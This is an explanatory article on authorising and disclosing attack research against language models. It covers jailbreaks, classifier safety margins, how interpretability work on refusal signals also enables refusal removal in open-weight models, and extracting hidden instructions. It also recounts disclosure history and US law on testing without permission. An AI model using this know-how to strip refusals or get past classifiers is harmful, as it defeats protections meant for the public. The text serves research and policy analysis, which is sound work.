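# Responsible research on attacks against deployed language models: authorisation, disclosure and the dual use of interpretability tools

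## What is attack research on language models, and why does it need rules?

Attack research on language models is the practice of trying to defeat an AI system's protections in order to learn where they fail. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce text itself, such as answers, essays and working computer code. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want them to help with nearly everything, but not with a few things such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Researchers test those limits by asking for the forbidden help in whatever way might get it. Some of them work for the developer, some work for governments or universities, and some are amateurs with an account and some spare time.

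A successful test produces knowledge that the developer could use to repair the system and a criminal could use to abuse it, however good the researcher's intentions. Most of the rules in this field, whether they come from statutes, company terms or professional habit, concern how to handle that knowledge. The rest concern whether the researcher was entitled to look for it.

### The layers around a deployed model

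A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help, and developers use several together. One is built into the model itself through training. Once a model has learned to write, people or other AI systems rate its answers, and the developer trains it further on those ratings until it declines harmful requests. Declining in this way is called a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but one that is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

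Developers of the most advanced models now routinely add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what the user sends and what the model writes back, and block the exchange when it looks dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones, so a developer has to choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates a buffer, which it calls a safety margin, that a truly harmful request has to cross before it gets an answer. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, and accepted that the classifiers would block some innocent questions.

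Developers also review stored conversations for patterns of abuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Developers may also limit which users can access which capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that advanced cybersecurity work with its new model, Astra, would at first be open only to a small group of testers, and that accounts it judged riskier would get a model with stricter refusals.

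A 2025 update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The last slice is society's ability to absorb damage that no technical measure stopped. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out that an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets past every layer. It also shows why a test result means little unless the reader knows which layers the tester faced. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, on the model without its production safeguards, and notes that such tests measure only one layer.

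### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, though developers define the word slightly differently. In OpenAI's tests, it means a prompt designed to get around refusal training, the innermost layer of safeguards. Anthropic uses it for a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers. A prompt that gets past refusal training but is blocked by a classifier is therefore a jailbreak in the first sense and arguably a failed one in the second, so people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened without noticing that their definitions differ. The broader definition suits outsiders better because they normally face the whole system.

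Jailbreaks also differ in how much they let an attacker do. In Anthropic's account, a minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that fell inside the safety margin and was very unlikely to do harm anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can keep reusing it. Breadth matters because causing real damage often takes several steps. A technique that works for only one step leaves the attacker to manage the others unaided, whereas a broader one is more likely to cover them all, as Anthropic pointed out in a later post on Fable 5's safeguards. Narrow and universal jailbreaks differ by degree, and a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scores breadth from zero to three, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability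 gains*.

Refusal training has improved a good deal. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and thinks it likely that someone will eventually find universal ones. It aims to keep narrow jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and have its own testers and partners find the serious ones first. The basic case for attack research is that these weaknesses exist whether or not well-intentioned researchers look for them, so it is better that they do.

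### Models that a developer can fix, and models that it cannot

The good that someone can do by finding a flaw in a model depends on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, alter them and run the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several arrangements in between, such as letting customers retrain a hosted model without holding its weights.

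A developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether after a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, trained a better classifier, and began restoring the model on 1 July. Developers can't do this with open weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere or already has one. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The safeguards are also weaker to begin with, because anyone with the weights can remove the filtering code or retrain the model until it stops refusing, then use it where no developer is watching.

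Open weights still have large benefits. Researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars can study a capable model, speakers of neglected languages can adapt one, and a hospital can use one while keeping its patients' records on its own machines. More people can also look for flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Open weights also create a risk for hosted models, because an attacker can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses that a similar hosted model shares while avoiding the hosted model's monitoring.

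### Interpretability and dual use

Developers design the process that trains a language model, but they don't write its abilities line by line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. In one approach, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In the other, they start from a concept they already have, such as "this request is about malware", and search for a pattern of internal activity that goes with it. A small detector for such a pattern is called a probe.

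Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals both monitoring a model for signs of danger and modifying its internals to change its behaviour. Monitoring is already a working safeguard. Probes are a promising alternative to having a second language model read every conversation, and they need less computation. OpenAI added classifiers that work on a model's internal activity to its defences for GPT-5.6. This is recent; in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described interpretability as having had little use in production systems. Modifying a model's internals can help attackers as well as defenders. Someone who understands which internal activity produces a refusal might strengthen it or, with access to the weights, change the model's internals so that it no longer refuses, which is called refusal removal.

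Knowledge or tools that can be used for both protection and harm are called dual use. The standard example, the software exploit, long predates language models. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A system administrator can run one against her own servers to find out whether they are vulnerable, and a thief can run the same code to attack them. CERT/CC (2000), an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, refused to distribute exploits, reasoning that few people benefit from having them compared with the number harmed by malicious users. It was willing to publish descriptions of the flaws themselves. Deciding how to handle a dual-use item therefore requires asking who gains more from that particular version of it, and the answer can change with the amount of detail.

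### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

CERT/CC reached that position after a long dispute. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a recollection on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes people often trading flaws in secret in the early days, though it also dates open discussion on internet newsgroups to around 1984. CERT/CC opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, and part of its job was to mediate between the people who found flaws and the vendors who could fix them. Critics found its early public advisories too vague to act on.

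In November 1993 one of those critics, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post full details of a flaw without waiting for an intermediary. In *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of 1990s hackers, Goerzen and Coleman describe the argument that followed. Supporters of full disclosure, as the movement became known, held that attackers already had these methods and that administrators needed them to check their own systems. Opponents replied that the posts equipped attackers, and that publishing a flaw to force a vendor to act was close to extortion.

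Publishing attacks did force vendors to act, though slowly. When a programmer released a tool in 1997 that exploited a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords, Microsoft denied that there was a security flaw. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of the hackers who had embarrassed it.

In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted the compromise that most people now associate with it. It would pass each report to the vendor promptly and publish it 45 days after receiving it, whether or not a fix existed. Active attacks could shorten the period, and flaws that required deep changes could lengthen it. CERT/CC thought 45 days was already a tough deadline for a large organisation. It also thought that staying silent until a fix arrived would fail, because researchers with no responsible way to publish tend to feel that they have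 no choice but to go public and coerce the vendor. CERT/CC existed before researchers rebelled against secrecy but adopted its deadline afterwards, so the usual story of secrecy, then openness, then compromise is a little too simple.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed period, called an embargo. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, developed alongside this practice, partly because companies wanted to avoid more embarrassing public posts. So did safe harbours, which are promises or legal rules that good-faith research will not lead to lawsuits, prosecution or a closed account. Research is in good faith if it aims to improve security and takes care to avoid harm. Researchers had reason to want this protection, since Goerzen and Coleman describe a threat of legal action that lasted well into the 2000s. All of these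 practices carry over to attacks on language models, but they assume a vendor who can fix the flaw. In *Why We Wrote This Guide*, CERT/CC doubts that this assumption suits at least some of the problems in AI.

### Three decisions

CERT/CC describes disclosure as repeatedly asking two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" Both arise after the discovery. Before that, a researcher who wants to test a hosted language model has to ask whether she is allowed to, because the model runs on someone else's computers under someone else's terms. Authorisation is permission from whoever controls a system to test it within a stated scope, so permission for one kind of test may not cover another. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own machine needs no access to anybody else's system, though the model's licence may still restrict her.

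The next question is whom to tell. The developer is the obvious recipient, but other developers' models may have the same weakness, and the publisher of an open-weight model can do little about copies already in circulation. The last question is what to publish. The options range from a bare statement that a weakness exists to a method that a stranger could follow. The choice depends largely on marginal risk, the harm that a publication adds to what people could already do without it. The earlier answers constrain the later ones. For example, a programme that grants permission to test may also require an embargo, and a researcher who tested without permission has a reason to tell nobody.

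Consider an invented doctoral student, Marta, who suspects that a hosted model's safeguards against cyber misuse have a gap. Her ordinary account forbids attempts to get round them, so she applies to the developer's testing programme, which admits her for cybersecurity only. She confirms the gap and finds that it is broader than she expected. She would like to know whether it extends to biology, but her permission doesn't cover that, so she reports what she has without testing further. She then tries the same technique on an open-weight model on her university's computers. It works again, so she has to notify a second organisation, and she suspects that several others have the same problem. The first developer asks for 90 days and repairs most of the problem in 60. The second thanks her and explains that it can improve only its next release. Her paper is now due, and her supervisor wants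 the full method in an appendix so that other laboratories can check the result, but existing copies of the open-weight model will still be vulnerable when the paper is published. She publishes the finding, the evidence that it is real and the defence that worked. She shares the prompts only with researchers whose identity she can confirm, which means the reviewers have to take part of the paper on trust.

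## How can tools that explain a model also weaken its safeguards?

Understanding what causes a safeguard's behaviour often means knowing how to change it. Marta found her gap by writing prompts. If she had instead studied the open-weight model's internal computation, she might have learned what its refusals depend on, and therefore what to change to stop them.

Tools that explain a model can weaken its safeguards because researchers test explanations by changing the model's internal activity. Suppose that a particular pattern of activity, or signal, appears whenever a model refuses a request. The signal might produce the refusal or merely accompany it, and further observation won't show which. Researchers therefore suppress the signal to see whether refusals depend on it, and add it to see whether it is enough to produce them. If suppressing it stops the refusals, the researchers have also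 learned how to disable them, whether or not they meant to.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe understanding and control as intertwined. They mostly count this as a benefit, but they note that censors could also use editing methods that could delete private data or dangerous knowledge from a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such techniques inherently dual-use, since a method that corrects a model's factual errors can insert falsehoods just as easily. The risk varies by tool. A detector that only reads a signal does not change the model. Research into what causes a refusal is better science than research into what accompanies one, but it also helps attackers more.

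### What researchers have learned about refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in the 13 open chat models they tested depended on a simple internal feature they could suppress. Two studies from 2025 complicated this finding, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many different signals could govern refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising a request as harmful and refusing it are separate processes, so a model's internal activity may still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak bypasses the refusal.

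Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to danger. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven sets of requests that models decline. Some requests were harmful, while others were too vague to answer, assumed that the model had a body, or only sounded dangerous. In three open models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, the researchers found that different kinds of refusal went with different signals. In Google's Gemma 2, most pairs of signals scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

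Yet amplifying any one of the signals had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. At the strength that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma 2, the model refused at least 92 per cent of the harmful test requests and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones, whichever signal they amplified. The refusals differed mainly in manner. One signal produced reminders that the model is not human, another produced curt expressions of confusion, and others produced warnings about the law. The researchers attribute this pattern to a core of components that the different kinds of refusal share and a longer list of components specific to a style or subject.

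Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made a more tightly controlled comparison, writing 213 sets of four prompts with matching topics and wording. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another asks for something it should not give out, such as the private number of a person who does. The other two are near-copies that the model ought to answer. Across six models, the similarity between the signals for the two kinds of refusal peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79. A detector trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, not far above guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared early stage determines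 whether the model refuses and later stages determine why.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) favours two separate mechanisms in Gemma 2 rather than a shared one, with one producing warnings about dangerous content and the other producing more general deflections. Joad and colleagues studied the same model, so the disagreement presumably comes from differences in method.

The 2024 account was therefore too simple, but the mechanism's complexity does not necessarily make it robust. Joad and colleagues found that many distinct signals behaved like a single control when manipulated. They make no claim about much larger models, and all of these experiments used open models, so the results don't establish how refusal works in the leading hosted models.

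### What defenders do with the same knowledge

Detection is the most developed protective use of these tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that monitors Claude's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic's previous system, which relied on classifiers that read only text, increased computation by 23.7 per cent. The new one adds about 1 per cent, because the probe reuses computation the model already does. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

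Google's probes for cyber misuse offer a similar saving. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they are about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent the doubtful ones, about 8 per cent, to a language model. But Google's researchers also found that their techniques did little to stop attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing that an attacker will find internal signals much harder to manipulate than a model's final answer. Its testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. However, they attacked the whole system, so the result does not show how much the probe contributed.

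Probes also raise false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that simple probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. This is compatible with Anthropic's much lower figure because most ordinary queries don't sound harmful, and a flag from Anthropic's probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

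Refusal research can also reveal weak safety training. Arditi and colleagues took their result as evidence that current methods are brittle, which a developer would want to know before releasing a model. The separation between recognising harm and refusing should also help developers diagnose failures, because a model that doesn't recognise a request as harmful probably needs different training from one that recognises the harm and answers anyway.

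A plausible explanation for a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee a way to fix it, though. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) examines whether some models comply with harmful requests because they are too accommodating in general. In one model, an intervention on an internal feature reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by 62 per cent relative to ordinary retraining, but increased refusal by only 2.1 per cent. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests a way to preserve refusals when a code-writing model's later training includes harmful material. It combines internal measurements with tests of the model's answers, on the grounds that neither is sufficient alone.

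Weakening a model's refusals can sometimes protect the user. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may need a careful reply more than a polite refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) investigates whether suppressing refusals in these conversations leads to appropriate replies.

### Repairing a compressed model

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used knowledge of how models refuse requests to repair unintended damage to safety from compression. Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. They can prune a model, which sets the less important parameters to zero, or quantise it, which stores parameters less precisely. Earlier research had found that pruned models lose more of their safety than quantised ones, and Chhabra and Khalili wanted to know why.

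Researchers compressed two open models, Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3 (eight billion), using two pruning methods and two quantisation methods, and compared the refusal signal before and after. Quantisation barely changed it, with similarity scores of at least 0.99. After pruning, the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

Chhabra and Khalili then adjusted the parameters of five pruned models to strengthen the original signal. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests under four conditions. The attack success rate fell in 16 of the 20 comparisons, by as much as 41 per cent. It stayed the same in three and rose by 2.4 per cent in one. Scores on five general tests changed by no more than two percentage points.

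The repair seems to help, but those percentages are relative and can make the benefit look larger than it is. One pruned version of Llama 3 had complied with about 4 per cent of plain harmful requests, so a reduction of a third meant it complied with roughly one fewer in a hundred. The researchers also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which will sometimes be wrong. Their explanation doesn't fit every case. In one pruned version of Llama 2, the similarity score fell to 0.35, yet the model was about as safe as the original in three of the four conditions. Chhabra and Khalili acknowledge that someone could create a similar method to make a model less safe.

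### What each use requires

These uses require different kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers), grey-box access to some of a model's internals, and white-box access to all of them. It counts the ability to retrain a model as part of white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom retraining in a separate category, so it is clearer to describe access by what a person can do.

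| Access | What a person can do | Protective use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send requests and read answers | Test a hosted model's safeguards from outside | Look for jailbreaks |
| Internal readings | Also observe the model's internal activity | Detect harmful requests, diagnose weak safety training | Look for requests that a detector misses |
| Parameters | Also alter or retrain the model | Confirm what a refusal depends on, repair a compressed model | Remove refusals |

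With a hosted model, the developer has all three kinds of access and an ordinary user has only the first. Outside evaluators often get no more than the user does, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. The developer's greater access helps the defence. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that a probe relies on information that an attacker limited to prompts cannot see.

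Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators deeper access through interfaces that would let them run some internal analyses without receiving the model's parameters. This would still carry some risk, because a leaked account of a classifier's blind spots would help an attacker who can only send prompts. A developer that lets customers retrain a hosted model takes a larger risk, because it gives them some power to alter the model even though it keeps the parameters.

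### Why open-weight models bear the direct risk

With an open-weight model, everyone has all three kinds of access, so the defender's advantage disappears. Probes like those that protect Claude and Gemini offer little help, because whoever runs the model can switch them off, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Developers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach is to train them in more deeply, and another is to encrypt the parameters so that a model will run or accept changes only after an authorised step. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that nobody has yet demonstrated this encryption on a frontier model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, expect that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to increase the amount of retraining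 required. Filtering whole areas of science out of the training data looks more durable, because a model that never learned a dangerous subject has less to reveal once it stops refusing, but the results have been mixed.

The risk to hosted models is indirect, since nobody can transplant an open-weight model's altered parameters into Claude. But Barez and colleagues warn that a published account of how a model refuses could help someone with access to that model write requests that avoid triggering the refusal. The same requests might work on a hosted model that is similar enough, a concern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises about open-weight models generally.

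In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe trained on one model stayed about as accurate on two others developed from it, and this held in four model families. This helps defenders who want to reuse a detector, but it also suggests that what an attacker learns about one model's internals may apply to its close relatives. It is much weaker evidence about a hosted model with no open relative, and any prompt that did carry over would still have to get past the hosted model's classifiers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) nevertheless treats dual-use risk as especially significant for attacks that transfer and for attacks on open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally.

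### How much does interpretability add for an attacker?

People who download a model can remove its refusals without interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues cite experiments going back to 2023 in which retraining weakened models' safeguards, sometimes with entirely benign data. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies this point to its own method. Attackers can already alter open-weight models more simply by retraining them or editing their parameters, and the method does not work on closed models because it needs access to their internals.

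This argument is convincing for most individual papers, but it is partly circular for the field as a whole, because interpretability research supplied some of those simpler edits. Arditi and colleagues considered their edit simpler and more efficient than retraining, so in 2024 it added at least some convenience. Once that paper was public, further work on the theory of refusal added much less, because the marginal risk is highest for the first result that makes a laborious task easy.

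Convenience matters most to people with some skill and little money. A well-funded group could retrain a model anyway, and someone with no technical skill can download a model someone else has already altered.

Attackers also gain less than defenders from a more detailed understanding of a model. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of analysis tool on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Someone who wants a model to stop refusing can accept a crude change, but a developer has to block harmful requests while answering harmless ones that closely resemble them. When Joad and colleagues used a crude change to push their models towards refusal, the models refused nearly everything. So the newer, finer-grained research on refusal probably favours defenders, especially those who run hosted models, which is relevant to whether researchers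 should publish it.

Another worry is that interpretability research will make AI systems more capable. Bereska and Gavves judge that it has historically had little such effect, but they list recent exceptions. Studies of the components that let models continue repeated patterns inspired new model designs, and a technique for reading a model's intermediate predictions inspired ways to save computation. They also say that automated interpretability research might let AI systems improve themselves rapidly. This danger doesn't depend on anyone misusing the research, because a developer using a paper to build a better model, as part of its ordinary work, may produce a powerful system before anyone knows how to make it safe. Screening papers for ways to remove refusals would not catch this, because a paper on producing the same answers with less computation need not mention refusals.

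## What does the law say about testing a model without permission?

Testing a hosted model without the developer's permission carries legal risks that studying one's own copy of an open-weight model mostly avoids. In the United States, a researcher may breach her contract with the developer, commit an offence under computer-misuse law, or violate the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. The model may also produce material that is a crime to possess. These risks are separate, so an exemption from the copyright rule is no defence to a hacking charge, and neither the exemption nor a defence to that charge obliges the developer to keep her account open.

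### Breaking the terms of service

Most of the practical trouble comes from the developer's terms of service. Anyone who opens an account accepts these terms, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards and limit how quickly a user can send requests. Breaking them is not in itself a crime, and a developer that sued would usually have to prove a loss to recover much money. The developer is more likely to close the account, which is serious for someone whose other research depends on it. The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that campaigns for legal protection of security research, told the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) that platforms may also block a person's email address, network address and credit card.

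After Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted material, the company banned him and added a warning to its terms about possible legal action. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney closed those too and kept the subscription fees. Some developers promise not to treat good-faith researchers this way, but the promise is voluntary.

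### Computer-misuse law and the 2022 policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It isn't obvious how this applies to someone who uses her own chatbot account to ask a question the developer has forbidden, since she hasn't broken into anything.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) helps a researcher who tests a model without permission. A police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns which parts of a computer people may enter, not why they enter them. By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends a jailbreak through an ordinary account is using a part of the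 system that is open to her. But the Court did not decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can limit access.

An earlier appeals court ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is less favourable to anyone a developer has already banned. The court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's systems after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban may be in a similar position, particularly if the developer has told her personally to stay away.

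In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Under the policy, such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer or more secure. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify. The department also said that some breaches of a website's terms, such as embellishing a dating profile, would not be enough for charges.

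The policy protects people only from federal prosecutors. States have their own computer-crime laws, and a developer can still sue under the federal Act, though it must usually show losses of at least $5,000.

It also fits some AI research better than other kinds. Testing whether a model will help someone break into a network is plausibly a search for a security flaw, but testing whether it rates job applicants differently by race is harder to describe that way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists inaccuracy, discrimination, toxicity, copyright infringement and synthetic intimate imagery among the problems that researchers test for but existing protections may not cover. A researcher could reasonably argue that a biased system is flawed and that correcting it makes its users safer, but would be relying on a prosecutor to agree.

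The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't mention AI. In its analysis of the Copyright Office's October 2024 decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the department had recently announced it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. That announcement did not grant any protections, so a bias researcher should not assume that the policy covers her unless its current wording says so. The department can revise that wording without going to Congress.

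### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure, such as the encryption on a DVD, that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright also protects software, and the systems around a chatbot consist of software, so researchers worried that a safeguard might count as such a measure and a jailbreak as circumventing it.

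Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing access controls on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) sets out the legal test. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban harms people's ability to make lawful uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to do so within three years. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but AI researchers doubted that it covered research on bias and other harmful output.

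According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study their biases, and share their findings and methods. His supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council, the bug bounty company HackerOne and a policy group called OpenPolicy, wanted it to cover research on sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other undesirable output as well. A group of academics joined them and suggested calling all of it "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such work.

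The opponents included an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group representing copyright owners. They argued that the exemption was broad enough to cover a Blu-ray player containing AI, and that its supporters had not identified any technical lock that blocked the research. In their view, the obstacle was the terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to waive.

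In October 2024, the Register recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Office did not object to the research. It thought the work probably didn't infringe copyright, and that if a developer did establish a claim, the researchers would have a strong argument under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. It refused the exemption from section 1201 because it agreed with the opponents about the terms of service. Researchers were struggling because other companies controlled the systems they wanted to study, and an exemption would not change that.

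The proposed wording covered research on a device that the researcher had lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner had given permission, so it did not fit a chatbot tested against its developer's wishes. The U.S. Copyright Office therefore considered the situation that researchers had complained about, which was testing hosted systems without permission, and examined each of the supposed locks.

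A login is an access control because it requires a password or other credential, so hacking through one could violate section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is using valid credentials, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without permission. The Copyright Office added that it was not endorsing the conduct, only finding that section 1201 doesn't cover it.

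A rate limit restricts how many requests a user can send in a given time, but the user can get past it by waiting, without supplying anything. The Office concluded that such limits do not control access in the sense section 1201 requires and that, even if they did, the methods researchers had described for dealing with them were unlikely to be circumvention. Spacing out requests, for example, is closer to complying with the limit.

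The Office took the same view of filters, hidden instructions that guide a model, and training to refuse. An enormous variety of prompts gets through all of these without any special key, so they do not control access. A jailbreak prompt did not seem to disable them either, because the system processes it like any other prompt and the safeguards remain in place afterwards. The Office thought that even a claim based on retraining a model would face several difficulties, partly because harmless retraining can accidentally weaken refusals.

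This reasoning is persuasive for the systems that researchers described in 2024, but it may be less so for some newer safeguards. OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to approved testers, and this restriction works much more like a login than a filter. Someone who used forgery to pass the approval check would have a weaker argument than someone who found an unexpected way to phrase a question.

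### The dispute over chilling effects

Supporters also argued that fear of section 1201 deterred research even if nobody had sued. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) said the large number of signatures on a letter asking for protection showed that the lack of clear legal cover was likely to deter researchers.

The Office wanted more specific evidence. *MasterKey* (2024), a study of jailbreaks by Deng and colleagues, left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. That was evidence that bans obstruct research, but the researchers didn't mention fear of copyright law. They had also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Southen had finished his project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. The academics themselves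 had written that the risk of losing an account could be enough to dissuade people.

This standard was hard to meet, since people who abandon a project out of fear seldom publish a paper about it. But the Office did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters. A few researchers describing work they had dropped because of section 1201, rather than because of a possible ban, would have made a better case.

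The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Office that new accounts and rate limits fell outside section 1201, but disagreed about at least one kind of jailbreak. Developers often give a model hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract those instructions was circumvention, because it gave the user access to text the system was supposed to withhold. The Office thought this was unlikely to be circumvention, on the evidence it had.

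NTIA also asked the Office to read the existing security exemption as covering some research on bias, arguing that discriminatory output could itself be a security flaw. The Office declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and because its requirement of a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission would have left most of the researchers' problem unsolved. The Office was also reluctant to authorise work on servers that researchers had no legal right to use, since someone else would be paying to run the large models.

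Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, general counsel of the US Copyright Office, explaining that NTIA tends to consider policy while the Office considers what section 1201 allows it to do. She said the Office's refusal to grant the exemption was not a judgement on the research.

### What the refusal is worth

Supporters of the exemption were fairly pleased despite the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose account stresses the Hacking Policy Council's close involvement, wrote that AI testers had cause to celebrate because they could now cite the Office if a developer threatened them under section 1201. In one respect the refusal is better than an exemption, because the Office's reasoning applies to anyone, while an exemption would have lasted three years and covered only research with an approved purpose. The Office also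 worried that granting an exemption would imply that everything outside it was illegal.

But this is an agency's interpretation, which a court could reject, whereas an exemption would have been law. It covers only the techniques that the Office discussed, and only when they are used by themselves. The Center warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose. The decision also has no effect on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which *Power Ventures* makes a second account risky, even though the Copyright Office found it unobjectionable under section 1201.

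### The 2027 cycle

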